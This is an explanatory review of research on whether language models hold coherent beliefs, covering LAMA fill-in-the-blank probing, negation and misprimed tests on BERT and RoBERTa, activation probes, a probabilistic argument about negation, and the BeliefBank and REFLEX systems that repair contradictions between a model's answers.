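# Do language models hold a coherent picture of the world? The evidence from negation and probing tests

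## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) wrote in *BeliefBank* that language models, computer programs that learn to predict text, "still behave as a source of noisy knowledge" and do not project "a coherent picture of the world". A noisy source often gives true answers, but its answers need not fit together. A coherent picture requires more, because its propositions are connected and accepting some commits the holder to others.

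Kassner and colleagues tied the contrast to an everyday notion of belief. On their account, a system appears to believe "eagles are birds" if its answers are consistent with that proposition and with its other beliefs, so one right answer is little evidence that it holds the belief. They expected the system to give the same answer to "Are eagles birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?". They also expected correct answers about what follows, such as that eagles have feathers and lay eggs, as far as the system's other knowledge allows.

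Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are language models rational?* that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a philosophical view on which a system has beliefs if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. If a model's behaviour is incoherent, nobody can reconstruct beliefs from it. The same study finds that the probabilities models state in words measure their beliefs fairly well, especially in highly capable models. Coherence also comes in degrees. In a talk abstract, Peter Clark, a co-author of *BeliefBank*, describes the world views of language models as "only partially coherent".

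### How facts get into a model, and out again

Training starts from a network whose parameters, or weights, are random numbers. The network reads text with a token (a word or a fragment of one) withheld, and outputs a probability for every token that could fill the gap. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. This first stage, called pretraining, runs over billions of words. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* that pretraining rewards plausible continuations regardless of whether they are true.

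Designs differ in which tokens the network has to predict. BERT, a model from 2018 on which researchers ran many of the early tests, is a masked model: training hides tokens at random positions, and the network uses the words on both sides of the gap. Today's chat models work from left to right. They predict each token only from those before it, so the probability of a whole text is a product of one-step predictions:

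p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1})

A left-to-right model can answer a question by producing one token after another, while BERT in its original form fills in blanks. Tests from 2020 and 2026 therefore usually differ in both the model and the form of the question.

The text passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and computes a new list from it. These lists are called activations. The network uses the final list to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which are all positive and sum to one.

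Facts can be recovered from a language model because many training texts that state them push the weights in similar directions; no component of the model is a list of facts. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts into pretraining and tracked their probabilities. Knowledge built up through many small updates, which decayed unless the fact appeared again. Rare facts are therefore encoded more weakly than frequent ones and are harder to retrieve, as *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) notes. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews evidence that factual associations sit mainly in the feed-forward (MLP) layers and that recall improves with the number of parameters. However, these layers occur throughout the network, and Kassner (2025), in *Consistency and Completeness of Knowledge Acquired by Language Models*, calls the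 storage diffuse and hard to access, interpret or control.

A model can also store a fact but fail to retrieve it when the request is worded differently. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small open model on the capitals of fictional countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Beforehand, one copy had been trained on other facts only as plain statements, and the other on those same facts in five forms, including questions and dialogue. Both completed "The capital of X is" correctly for more than 99% of the new facts. Given the list-style request "- Capital of X:", which was new to both, the first copy produced the right capital 0.0% of the time and the second 97.7%. The first copy had still stored the facts, because its score on the list form rose from zero to 96.3% when the researchers replaced the activations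 just before the answer with those from a statement-style request. A wrong answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact.

New text can change a model's answers in two ways. Finetuning continues the training on chosen text and changes the weights. Information in context is put in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. In an example of the second from Kassner and colleagues, their model answered "yes" when asked whether a swallow has gills, but "no" when "Swallows are not fish" came before the question. *The Future of Facts* reviews research showing that finetuning on "A is B" does not teach a model "B is A", and that finetuning generalises substantially worse than in-context information on reversals and syllogisms.

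### LAMA and the model as knowledge base

A conventional knowledge base stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked how well a language model could serve as one. Their test, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), uses hand-written templates to turn each triple into a cloze (fill-in-the-blank) question, such as "Dante was born in [MASK]". They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing object. The facts came from Wikipedia and Wikidata, from ConceptNet (a collection of commonsense statements) and from 305 rewritten quiz-style questions. Each model ranked about 21,000 candidate tokens, and the main score is the share of questions for which it ranked the correct token first.

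Petroni and colleagues compared BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, with two baselines on the largest set, about 34,000 Wikidata facts. The first baseline always guesses the objects that occur most often for a given relation. The second is a system that extracts facts from text. It received sentences known to state the facts and generous help in matching names.

| Type of relation | Commonest-object guess | Extraction system | BERT-large |
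|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (e.g. capital of) | 1.8% | 10.0% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one | 23.9% | 33.8% | 34.2% |
| Many-to-many | 22.0% | 36.7% | 24.3% |
| All 41 relations | 22.0% | 33.8% | 32.3% |

BERT-large, with no training for the task and no text to consult, came close to a system that was given the relevant sentences. Much of the talk of models as knowledge bases comes from that result. The table also shows that the knowledge was uneven. The 74.5% score covers only two relations and fewer than 3% of the facts. BERT-large barely beat the guessing baseline on many-to-many relations, and it scored 19.2% on commonsense statements from ConceptNet.

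The scores could understate or overstate BERT's factual knowledge. Petroni and colleagues regard them as a lower bound, since another template might have drawn out more. The marking is also strict. BERT-large's top answer for "English bulldog is a subclass of [MASK]" was "dogs", which was marked wrong because the key has "dog". The right object was among the top ten in around 60% of cases. But Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT might have learned which objects tend to appear near which subjects without understanding how they are related. For Francesco Bartolomeo Conti's birthplace, BERT-large assigned probabilities of about 17% each to Rome and Florence and 15% to Naples. The correct answer is Florence, but the probabilities look like a fair summary of where an Italian with that name might come from.

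### Three checks for coherence

LAMA marks each answer separately. Coherence concerns how answers fit together, and there are three basic ways to check it.

The paraphrase check prompts a model for the same fact in different words. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that completes "Seinfeld originally aired on [MASK]" with NBC and "Seinfeld premiered on [MASK]" with ABC. Both are real American television networks, so each answer is plausible alone, but the two answers contradict each other. A reader can see this without knowing which network is right.

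The negation check compares a model's answers to a statement and its denial. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work on logical consistency, reports that Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?".

The implication check tests whether a model accepts the consequences of its beliefs. In another case from Cheng and colleagues, the question-answering model Macaw answered that a magpie is a bird, that a bird has wings, and that a magpie does not have wings. Any two of these answers could be true together, so a test that compared only pairs would miss the contradiction.

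A system can be accurate without being coherent, and it can be perfectly coherent but mostly wrong. Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a set of 328 paraphrased patterns for 38 relations, and included a baseline that always gives the most common object for a relation. Its answer never changes, so it is 100% consistent, but it is right 23.1% of the time. In an example from Kassner, a model that treats "a poodle is a bird" and "birds have wings" as true infers that poodles have wings, which is false but follows from the premises.

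In ParaRel, BERT-large did better than the baseline on accuracy, at 48.1%, but much worse on consistency, at 61.1%. (The accuracy is higher than in LAMA partly because the model chose only among possible objects for the relation.) At least one wording drew out the right answer for 65.7% of the facts, but every wording did so for only 29.5%. The first figure measures what the model "knows" if that means the fact is somewhere in the weights, and the second if it means the model can be relied on to produce the fact. The retrieval experiment by Jang and colleagues suggests that part of such a gap may come from the wording of the request.

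Recent models are highly accurate but less coherent. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 yes-or-no style logic questions and four reformulations of each, using devices such as double negation and the passive voice. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of cases. If its errors had been independent and no more frequent than on the original questions, it would have gotten all five right in about 95% of cases, so the reformulations caused most of the failures. OpenAI's o4-mini, built for step-by-step reasoning, got every version right in 96.9% of cases.

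These two studies define "consistency" differently. Elazar and colleagues count two matching answers as consistent even if both are wrong. Gu and Chen require every answer to be correct, so their consistency score can never exceed accuracy, and wrong answers that agree with each other count as a failure. Their score is closer to accuracy on a harder set of questions. It still reveals contradictions, because a model that answers the original question correctly and a logically equivalent version incorrectly has given incompatible answers.

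### Two meanings of "world model" and two of "probe"

Kassner and colleagues also wrote that inconsistent answers leave a model's "world model" unclear. By this term they meant a body of beliefs, a connected set of propositions that the model treats as true and reasons from. Other researchers use it for a state tracker, an internal representation of a system's current state that the model uses to produce its output. Mahowald and colleagues similarly distinguish factual knowledge and common sense from situation tracking, the ability to keep track of objects and people as a text unfolds.

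Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use "world model" in the state-tracking sense. Their first example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network contains a simplified floor plan with the robot's position on it. They insist that the term describes what is inside the network, and that good performance is not enough to show a world model is there. A program could predict every board position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, and they see little use in saying that it has a model of the game.

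Evidence for one kind of world model is not evidence for the other. A network might keep perfect track of a game board and still give contradictory answers about magpies, and a network with consistent general knowledge might lose track of who is holding the keys in a story. Engineers also use the term for a system that predicts how an environment will change in response to an agent's actions, as the survey *World Models* (2026) explains. Li and colleagues leave actions aside and ask only whether the network represents the current state.

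"Probe" also has two meanings. In a behavioural probe such as LAMA, researchers give the model a question or an incomplete sentence and look at its answer. An activation probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal numbers, called activations, to detect a property such as whether a statement is true or which piece occupies a square. They usually keep the classifier very simple because a powerful one might compute the property itself, and its success would then be weak evidence about the model. Often the classifier is linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold.

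AUROC is a common score for such classifiers. For a classifier of truth, it equals the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. A score of 0 means the classifier separates the two groups perfectly but ranks them in reverse, which is different from finding no signal.

The two kinds of probe can disagree, as when a model gives a false answer but a classifier recovers the true one from its activations. A classifier may also find information that the model never uses. Researchers therefore often run an intervention, in which they change the activations and see whether the output changes. Jang and colleagues did this with the activations just before the answer.

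### Why negation is a natural test

A proposition and its negation cannot both be true, so anyone who believes p should reject not-p. Kassner and colleagues built this into their definitions, under which labelling a sentence false amounts to believing its negation. The negation check requires no further knowledge of the world, whereas the implication check needs an extra premise, and such premises often have exceptions. In the examples from *BeliefBank*, the rule that a dog has a tail has a weight of 0.8 out of 1. The paraphrase check depends on a judgement that two wordings mean the same. Elazar and colleagues use the term "quasi-paraphrases" for this reason, and they do not count it as a contradiction if a model gives a city as someone's birthplace in one answer and the country in another.

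Negation tests are also easy to write and hard to pass by word association alone. Inserting "not" reverses a sentence's polarity (whether it affirms or denies) but leaves almost every other word in place. This should hardly change a model's answers if they come mostly from which words tend to occur together, as Petroni and colleagues feared, but should change them a great deal if they come from something like a belief.

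But a model that fails may have no settled view of the fact, or it may have one and handle the word "not" badly. Both produce the same wrong answer, so a single negated question cannot distinguish them. This uncertainty affects the 2021 judgement, because the only work Kassner and colleagues cited for it was a 2020 experiment in which Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze added negation to the LAMA questions.

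## Negated fill-in-the-blank questions put to BERT

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, expected a model with factual knowledge to change its answer when "Birds can [MASK]" became "Birds cannot [MASK]". Kassner (2023), in *Structured Knowledge in Language Models*, summed up the problem of negation as "Enormous progress but still not solved". The experiment, published at a conference in 2020, is now dated because it tested models from 2018 and early 2019, but researchers still reuse its questions.

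### Negating LAMA

LAMA builds most of its questions from one template per relation, so a few dozen edits were enough to negate tens of thousands of questions. For example, "The theory of relativity was developed by [MASK]" became "The theory of relativity was not developed by [MASK]". Kassner and Schütze negated the quiz-style questions by hand. They kept only 2,996 of the 11,458 ConceptNet statements, mostly short ones that were easy to negate. In total, this gave 42,867 negated sentences, each paired with its original.

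Kassner and Schütze tested five models: BERT-base and BERT-large, two versions of ELMo (an older kind of network that processes text word by word) and Transformer-XL, which works from left to right. For each question and its negation, they compared the model's two lists of candidate words, ranked by probability. Rank correlation measures how similar the two rankings are, with 100% meaning identical. Top-answer overlap is the share of pairs in which the same word came first. They assumed that the correct answers to a question and its negation should not overlap, and took high values on either measure as a sign that the model did not understand negation.

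| Source of the facts | Pairs | BERT-large, rank correlation | BERT-large, same top answer | ELMo 5.5B, same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE, place of birth | 2,937 | 88.3% | 20.1% | 22.9% |
| Google-RE, date of birth | 1,825 | 56.8% | 0.3% | 7.5% |
| Google-RE, place of death | 765 | 87.0% | 13.2% | 80.7% |
| Wikidata, one-to-one | 937 | 47.2% | 22.7% | 56.5% |
| Wikidata, many-to-one | 20,006 | 84.8% | 45.0% | 89.4% |
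| Wikidata, many-to-many | 13,096 | 88.9% | 54.2% | 80.5% |
| ConceptNet | 2,996 | 88.6% | 31.3% | 53.5% |
| Quiz-style questions | 305 | 86.5% | 41.9% | 53.1% |

Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models "poorly distinguish positive and negative sentences". This fits BERT-large's rank correlations, which are above 84% in six of the eight groups, but it fits the model's top answers less well. The top answer was the same for both sentences in 0.3% to 54.2% of pairs, depending on the group, and in roughly 42% when the groups are weighted by size. BERT-large therefore changed its top answer more often than it kept it, and the conclusion describes ELMo better.

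The examples below come from BERT-large, with the published log probabilities converted to approximate percentages.

| Question | Top answer | Top answer with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Birds can [MASK] | fly, 61% | fly, 74% |
| A beagle is a type of [MASK] | dog, 90% | dog, 82% |
| Platonism is named after [MASK] | Plato, 22% | Plato, 79% |
| Marcel Oopa died in the city of [MASK] | Paris, 10% | Paris, 9% |
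| Lexus is owned by [MASK] | Toyota, 25% | Ferrari, 37% |

For birds and Platonism, negation made the false completion more probable. The Lexus answers are what a competent speaker might give. They also show why the two measures differ. Both lists have carmakers at the top and irrelevant words at the bottom, so the rankings stay similar even though the first answer changes from Toyota to Ferrari.

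A reviewer asked whether high rank correlation was a reliable sign of failure. In response, Kassner and Schütze compared pairs of affirmative questions about different people, such as where Einstein and Newton were born. Adding "not" to a question usually changed BERT-large's ranking of possible answers less than changing the subject did. This shows that "not" had a weak effect, but it does not establish how large the effect should have been.

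BERT can also change its answer without understanding the negation. For "The capital of X is not [MASK]", its top words were "listed", "known" and "mentioned", which are common continuations of "is not". The overlap on dates of birth was near zero because "not born in" followed by a year is rare in text, and the predictions were often nonsense.

### Misprimed questions and an artificial language

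The second test was based on priming, a psychological effect in which one stimulus influences the response to the next. Kassner and Schütze put a misleading word and a question mark in front of questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. When "Birds can [MASK]" became "Talk? Birds can [MASK]", the model's top answer changed from "fly" to "talk".

How much precision fell depended on the word added to the question. On the largest group, 7,034 many-to-one Wikidata facts, a random word such as "Dinosaurs?" cut precision from 100% by 22.1 points, and a correct answer to another question about the same relation cut it by 48.3. A wrong answer that BERT-large had ranked highly cut it by 59.9 points, or by 41.2 when 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know." separated that answer from the question. On places of birth, highly ranked wrong answers cut precision by 99.5 points, leaving almost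 no correct answers.

Kassner and Schütze argued that such words would not mislead a person, though they ran no human comparison. The format is also odd: a one-word question often introduces the topic of the next sentence, so "Talk? Birds can talk" is a possible exchange. Kassner and Schütze acknowledged that their automatically generated misprimes were unnatural and gave a more natural example, in which BERT completed "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of [MASK]" with "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem".

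For a third test, they trained BERT-base from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. The language had 200 subjects in ten groups, and 20 adjectives in ten pairs of opposites. Members of a group shared the same properties, and if "x is good" was true, so was "x is not bad". For 70% of the subjects, the training text contained both kinds of sentence. For the rest, it contained only one kind, and the researchers kept the other for testing. BERT could in principle have inferred the missing sentences from the opposites or from other members of the group.

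BERT scored 0.9 on sentences from training and 0.2 on unseen ones, whether affirmative or negated. The paper's appendix instead describes test accuracy as levelling off around 0.5, which is chance, but neither figure indicates generalisation. After finetuning to label sentences as true or false, BERT scored 1.0 on unseen sentences, so the network could learn the rule when training directly rewarded doing so. But the jump from 0.2 to 1.0 also reflects a change of task, from filling a blank to judging a complete sentence.

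### The inference to "shallow pattern matching"

Kassner and Schütze assumed that a model that recalls a fact and understands "not" will drop the true answer when the sentence is negated. BERT-large often kept it, so they inferred that its answers depended mostly on which words occur together in training text, such as "Quran" and "religious", and little on "not". Mispriming supported this inference, because a single irrelevant word could displace a correct answer. In the artificial language, BERT memorised negated facts but did not derive new ones. They concluded that how models answer LAMA questions is closer to "relatively shallow pattern matching" than to factual recall and inference.

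The negation results don't fully support the last step, because a model that recalls a fact but mishandles "not" would give the same answers. Mispriming is better evidence against firm factual recall, since misprimed questions contain no negation. But a wrong answer to a misprimed question does not show that the fact is missing from the weights.

### Blanks with many right answers

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) point out in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* that only a few words truthfully complete "A robin is a [MASK]", but a huge number truthfully complete "A robin is not a [MASK]". A model may therefore spread its probability over many true answers and still rank a false one first. This could explain the Marcel Oopa case, where "Paris" came first with only 9%, but not "Birds cannot fly" at 74% or "Platonism is not named after Plato" at 79%.

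Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, avoided this problem in an earlier set of tests. She judged that negated blanks had too many possible answers to score for accuracy, so she compared the probabilities of two chosen words. For example, "bird" is the true word after "A robin is a", and "tree" is the true word after "A robin is not a". Across 72 such sentences, both sizes of BERT gave the true word the higher probability in all the affirmative sentences and none of the negated ones.

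Ettinger took these sentences from a 1983 study of people. An electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word showed the same pattern, favouring "bird" even after "A robin is not a". People reject "A robin is not a bird" when they have time to judge it, so a quick expectation about the next word can differ from a belief. BERT's fill-in answers may resemble the expectation more than the judgement.

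Ettinger's results also changed with the type of sentence. On a supplementary set of 16 items, BERT-large gave the true word a higher probability than the false one in all the negated sentences designed to sound natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". It did so in none of the less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad". Ettinger suspected that the natural kind is more common in training text. Even for the natural sentences, BERT-large's top candidates after "quitting isn't very" included both "easy" and "difficult".

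LAMA also forces a model to answer every question. Kassner and Schütze acknowledged this and looked for a probability below which an answer could count as "don't know". The false answers to negated questions were usually somewhat less probable than the answers to the original questions, but no single threshold separated them. Any cut-off that rejected "Platonism is not named after Plato" at 79% would also reject "Lexus is owned by Toyota" at 25%. The lack of a way to abstain is therefore a flaw in the test, but a cut-off based on BERT's probabilities would not have fixed it.

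### Is negation too rare in text?

Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT did badly because negated sentences are uncommon in its training text. However, Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, cite an estimate that about 25% of English sentences contain negation. The particular kind of negated sentence in the test is rare, though. As Kassner explained in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don't Know What Stuff Isn't*, someone who gives a date of birth has already ruled out every other date and has no reason to list them.

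The rarity of negation probably doesn't fully explain BERT's failures, because BERT also failed to generalise with the artificial language, in which half the sentences were negated. Rezaei and Blanco suggest that pretraining gives too little practice with cases where "not" changes whether a text makes sense. They trained BERT-large further to tell a real next sentence from the same sentence with its polarity reversed. Its accuracy on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages containing negation, rose only from 48.5% to 51.9%. The share of questions it answered correctly for both the original passage and all three edited versions rose from 3.6% to 11.1%.

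Singh, Goel and colleagues, in *Probing Negation in Language Models*, propose a different problem with the training text. "The boy was born in America" and "The boy was not born in America" can both be true if they are about different boys. A model trained on both sentences, without context showing which boy is meant, could learn to predict "America" with or without the "not". This would make "not" hard to learn even from many examples. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not tested it directly.

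### Masked models with more context

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, question whether "fly" is a bad prediction after "Birds cannot". Someone might say "Birds cannot fly" while looking at ostriches, or read it in a multiple-choice exam. "Birds cannot breastfeed" is more accurate, but people may have fewer occasions to say it. The same objection applies to Ettinger's two-word choice, since hardly anyone says that a robin is not a tree.

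They therefore supplied the relevant fact in a preceding sentence. One example states that an architect called Jessica "doesn't like to sail", then continues: "However, she does like to [MASK]." Repeating "sail" would contradict the first sentence, so ruling it out takes no outside knowledge. The best model was a version of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, trained further on Wikipedia sentences. It repeated the verb in roughly 8% of cases when the first sentence excluded it, against about 52% when the first sentence was affirmative. Almost all the models repeated excluded verbs less often than permitted ones.

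Kletz and colleagues found that these comparisons changed other wording as well as the negation. For instance, the affirmative sentences used "tries to sail as often as possible", and some versions added "really". When they reran part of the test with "really does like to", BERT-large repeated the excluded verb 96.3% of the time. They then wrote stricter pairs, such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to [MASK]", and kept only those for which the model repeated the verb. The table shows how far repetition fell from 100% after each change.

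| Change | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negate the second sentence (should fall) | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| Negate the first sentence (should fall) | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| Negate both (should barely fall) | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| Add "very" to the second (should barely fall) | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

Adding "very" affected BERT-base far more than adding "not". BERT-large did react to "not" in the second sentence, but it reacted almost as strongly to "very", so its reaction is weak evidence of sensitivity to negation. Only RoBERTa-large roughly followed the expected pattern. In a further check of this model, negation had much less effect when the two sentences named different people, as it should. But the model still repeated the forbidden verb in 17% to 35% of the negated cases in the table.

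These results narrow the 2019 conclusion but don't overturn it. BERT handled "not" badly even when the context left no doubt about the right answer. Not every masked model failed this way, and RoBERTa-large shows that pretraining on ordinary text can make a model partly sensitive to negation.

BERT's successors encode whether a sentence contains "not", but they don't reliably apply it. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) found that classifiers given the activations for one other word in the sentence detected "not" with 72% to 77% accuracy. The classifiers did slightly better with words inside the part of the sentence that "not" negates. But similar classifiers for "often" and "house" also did better within the same clause, so the networks may only be encoding clause boundaries. Using whole-sentence activations, Singh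 and colleagues detected "not" with about 98% accuracy in RoBERTa, but found that the network's apparent signal for truth did not reverse with the negation.

### Asher and Bhar's argument from probability

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that the fault lies deeper than any test result. They define a "strong hallucination" as a case where a model's probability for a claim could not be right in any possible world. Their proof compares two sets of rules. For a proposition φ and its negation, the laws of probability require

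P(φ) + P(not-φ) = 1

A language model, however, divides a total probability of 1 among all strings of a given length. If any string other than "φ" and "not-φ" has a nonzero probability, the probabilities of those two sum to less than 1. Logical truths raise the same difficulty. Each should have probability 1, but there are many sentences of the form "not both Q and not-Q", and they cannot all have probability 1.

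Asher and Bhar illustrate the consequence with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. If a model gives "φ" and "not-φ" a combined probability below 1, a bookmaker can sell it a bet that neither is true. The model should accept the bet at suitable odds, and it will lose whatever the facts are. Asher and Bhar grant that models may have some grasp of negation in simple contexts, as Gubelmann and Handschuh found, but reply that this does not change the underlying distribution.

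The arithmetic is correct, but the proof treats the probability of a string as a degree of belief that the string is true, and these are different quantities. A person who is certain that it is raining may be very unlikely to say "It is raining" next, and the probabilities of that person saying it or its negation also sum to far less than 1. The proof therefore shows that string probabilities cannot serve directly as beliefs, but it leaves open whether a model has coherent beliefs that researchers could measure in another way.

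Their proposed repair answers a negated question by taking the model's top five answers to the affirmative version and reversing their order. On 51 of Kassner and Schütze's questions, BERT-base had given the same answer to both versions in 26 cases and RoBERTa-large in 32; the repair cut both to zero. It has a similar limit, though, because reversing the order guarantees a different first answer but not a true one. Ettinger reports BERT-large's top five for "A hammer is a" as "hammer", "tool", "weapon", "nail" and "device", so the repair would produce the false statement "A hammer is not a device". The repair would also leave rank correlation across a full vocabulary almost unchanged, which is another reason to doubt that measure.

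Asher and Bhar's results suggest that yes/no questions are a better format. They finetuned BERT-large and RoBERTa-large to answer questions, then gave them contexts such as "There was no red car" and asked "Was there a red car?". Both models scored 100% on both affirmative and negated contexts. When "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, their probabilities sum to 1 and the proof no longer applies.

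## BeliefBank: counting and repairing contradictions between answers

Yes-or-no questions also let researchers count contradictions. For *BeliefBank*, Kassner and colleagues asked a question-answering model thousands of them, stored the answers outside the model and checked the collection against a list of rules. They wanted to prevent contradictions like those they recorded from a real model, which answered that oxygen is colourless and then that it is blue. It then answered that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green.

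The experiment used a narrower working definition of belief than their everyday notion: a system believes a sentence if its stored answer is "yes".

### Beliefs, constraints and τ

A stored belief is a triple of a sentence, a label (true or false) and a weight between 0 and 1. In ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9), the weight is the model's confidence in its answer. A constraint links the label of one sentence to the label of another, and its weight is the penalty for breaking it:

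"X is a bird" is true → "X is a fish" is false, weight 1.0

X stands for any animal or plant, so one rule covers many sentences. Inconsistency, written τ (tau), is a fraction:

τ = violated constraints / applicable constraints

A constraint applies if the system believes its condition, and the system violates it if it doesn't also believe the conclusion. Consistency is 1 − τ, where τ is the fraction of applicable constraints that the system violates.

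A constraint doesn't count if the system disbelieves its condition, so a system that answered "no" to everything would never violate one. To discourage this, Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules in the reverse direction, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog or a cat or …".

The researchers took 1,836 hand-filtered implications from ConceptNet and added 388 pairs of mutually exclusive categories. Each pair gave two rules, for a total of 2,612 constraints. They approximated mutual exclusivity by treating sibling categories in a taxonomy, such as birds and fish, as incompatible. For 85 animals and plants, they labelled some basic facts by hand and used the rules to infer the rest, which produced 12,525 labelled facts. They call the labels "silver" because the rules have exceptions.

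The model was Macaw, which its developers had finetuned on about 400,000 questions and answers. Its raw answers violated 27.5% of the applicable constraints. It accepted about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of the sentences it accepted were true. For example, it answered "true" to "A poodle is a bathroom." Many of its contradictions may therefore come from a tendency to accept sentences rather than from firm beliefs that conflict.

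### How the solver decides which answer to change

The first repair uses a weighted MaxSAT solver, a program that labels a set of sentences true or false so as to make the total penalty for broken rules as small as possible. Kassner and colleagues treated each of the model's answers as a further constraint, so changing an answer costs as much as the model's confidence in it. (They first rescaled the confidences with a factor tuned on separate data, which the example below leaves out.)

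Suppose the model answers "yes" to "a swallow is a bird" with confidence 0.9 and "yes" to "a swallow is a fish" with confidence 0.6. Two exclusion rules, each with weight 1, connect the sentences: a bird is not a fish, and a fish is not a bird. The model accepts the condition of each rule, so both rules apply, and its answers violate both. So τ = 2/2 = 1, and consistency is zero. The solver can choose among four labellings.

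| Labelling | Penalty for broken rules | Penalty for changed answers | Total cost | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both answers | 1 + 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Change "fish" to false | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0/1 = 0 |
| Change "bird" to false | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0/1 = 0 |
| Change both to false | 0 | 0.9 + 0.6 | 1.5 | no rule applies |

Changing either answer alone would bring τ down to zero, so the choice between them depends on the model's confidence. Giving up the belief that a swallow is a fish carries the smallest penalty because the model is less confident in that answer.

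Other beliefs can change the outcome. Suppose the two confidences were reversed, with 0.6 for "bird" and 0.9 for "fish". With only these two beliefs, the solver would wrongly drop "bird". Now add the belief that a swallow has feathers, with confidence 0.8, and a rule of weight 0.5 that anything with feathers is a bird. The penalty for dropping "bird" is now 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the penalty for dropping "fish" is 0.9, so the solver drops "fish" instead.

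In one real case, Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver marked "vertebrate" as false, because marking "plant" as false would have conflicted with "a pine is a tree" and many other answers. The same mechanism can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because rats share features with cats, such as having tails and catching mice.

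### What the repairs achieved

The second repair, called feedback, puts three earlier answers in front of each new question. Kassner and colleagues tried two ways of choosing them. On-topic feedback picks at random from stored beliefs about the same animal or plant. Relevant feedback uses the constraints to find the beliefs that would clash most with a "yes" or a "no".

The questions came in ten batches, and the table shows the scores after the last batch. Accuracy here is an F1 score, which combines the share of true sentences that the system accepts with the share of accepted sentences that are true.

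| Configuration | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency (1 − τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw's raw answers | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| On-topic feedback | 77.8% | 72.3% |
| Relevant feedback | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| Relevant feedback and solver | 86.6% | 97.0% |

The solver's high consistency is expected, since it minimises violations of the same rules that τ counts. The 16.5-point gain in accuracy is more interesting, but it is partly due to the rules having also helped to produce the answer key, so that answers that obey them tend to match it. The solver also uses outside knowledge that Macaw didn't have to supply, such as the rule that birds are not fish.

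On-topic feedback is a cleaner test because it gives the model only its own earlier answers. It raised accuracy by 8.5 points. Random beliefs about other animals and plants made no significant difference, so the gain didn't come merely from having more text in the prompt. Consistency, however, did not change.

Feedback can also spread mistakes. Given the earlier wrong answer "A poodle is not a mammal" as context, Macaw no longer answered that a poodle is a dog.

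### REFLEX: rules from the model itself

BeliefBank needed people to supply its constraints. REFLEX, the system introduced in *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), gets them from the model instead. It turns each option in a multiple-choice question into a statement and asks the model for premises that would support it. It then asks the model whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the statement, and repeats these steps for each premise. REFLEX also adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. A MaxSAT solver then makes the resulting network, which averages more than 350 nodes per question, as consistent as it can.

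In one case, the model answered "true" to the statements that heating ice will melt it, that melting ice leaves a puddle, and that these two statements imply that heating ice will leave a puddle. But it answered "false" to the conclusion. The solver correctly changed that answer to "true."

The underlying model was Entailer, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, and its weights stayed fixed throughout.

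| Question set | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
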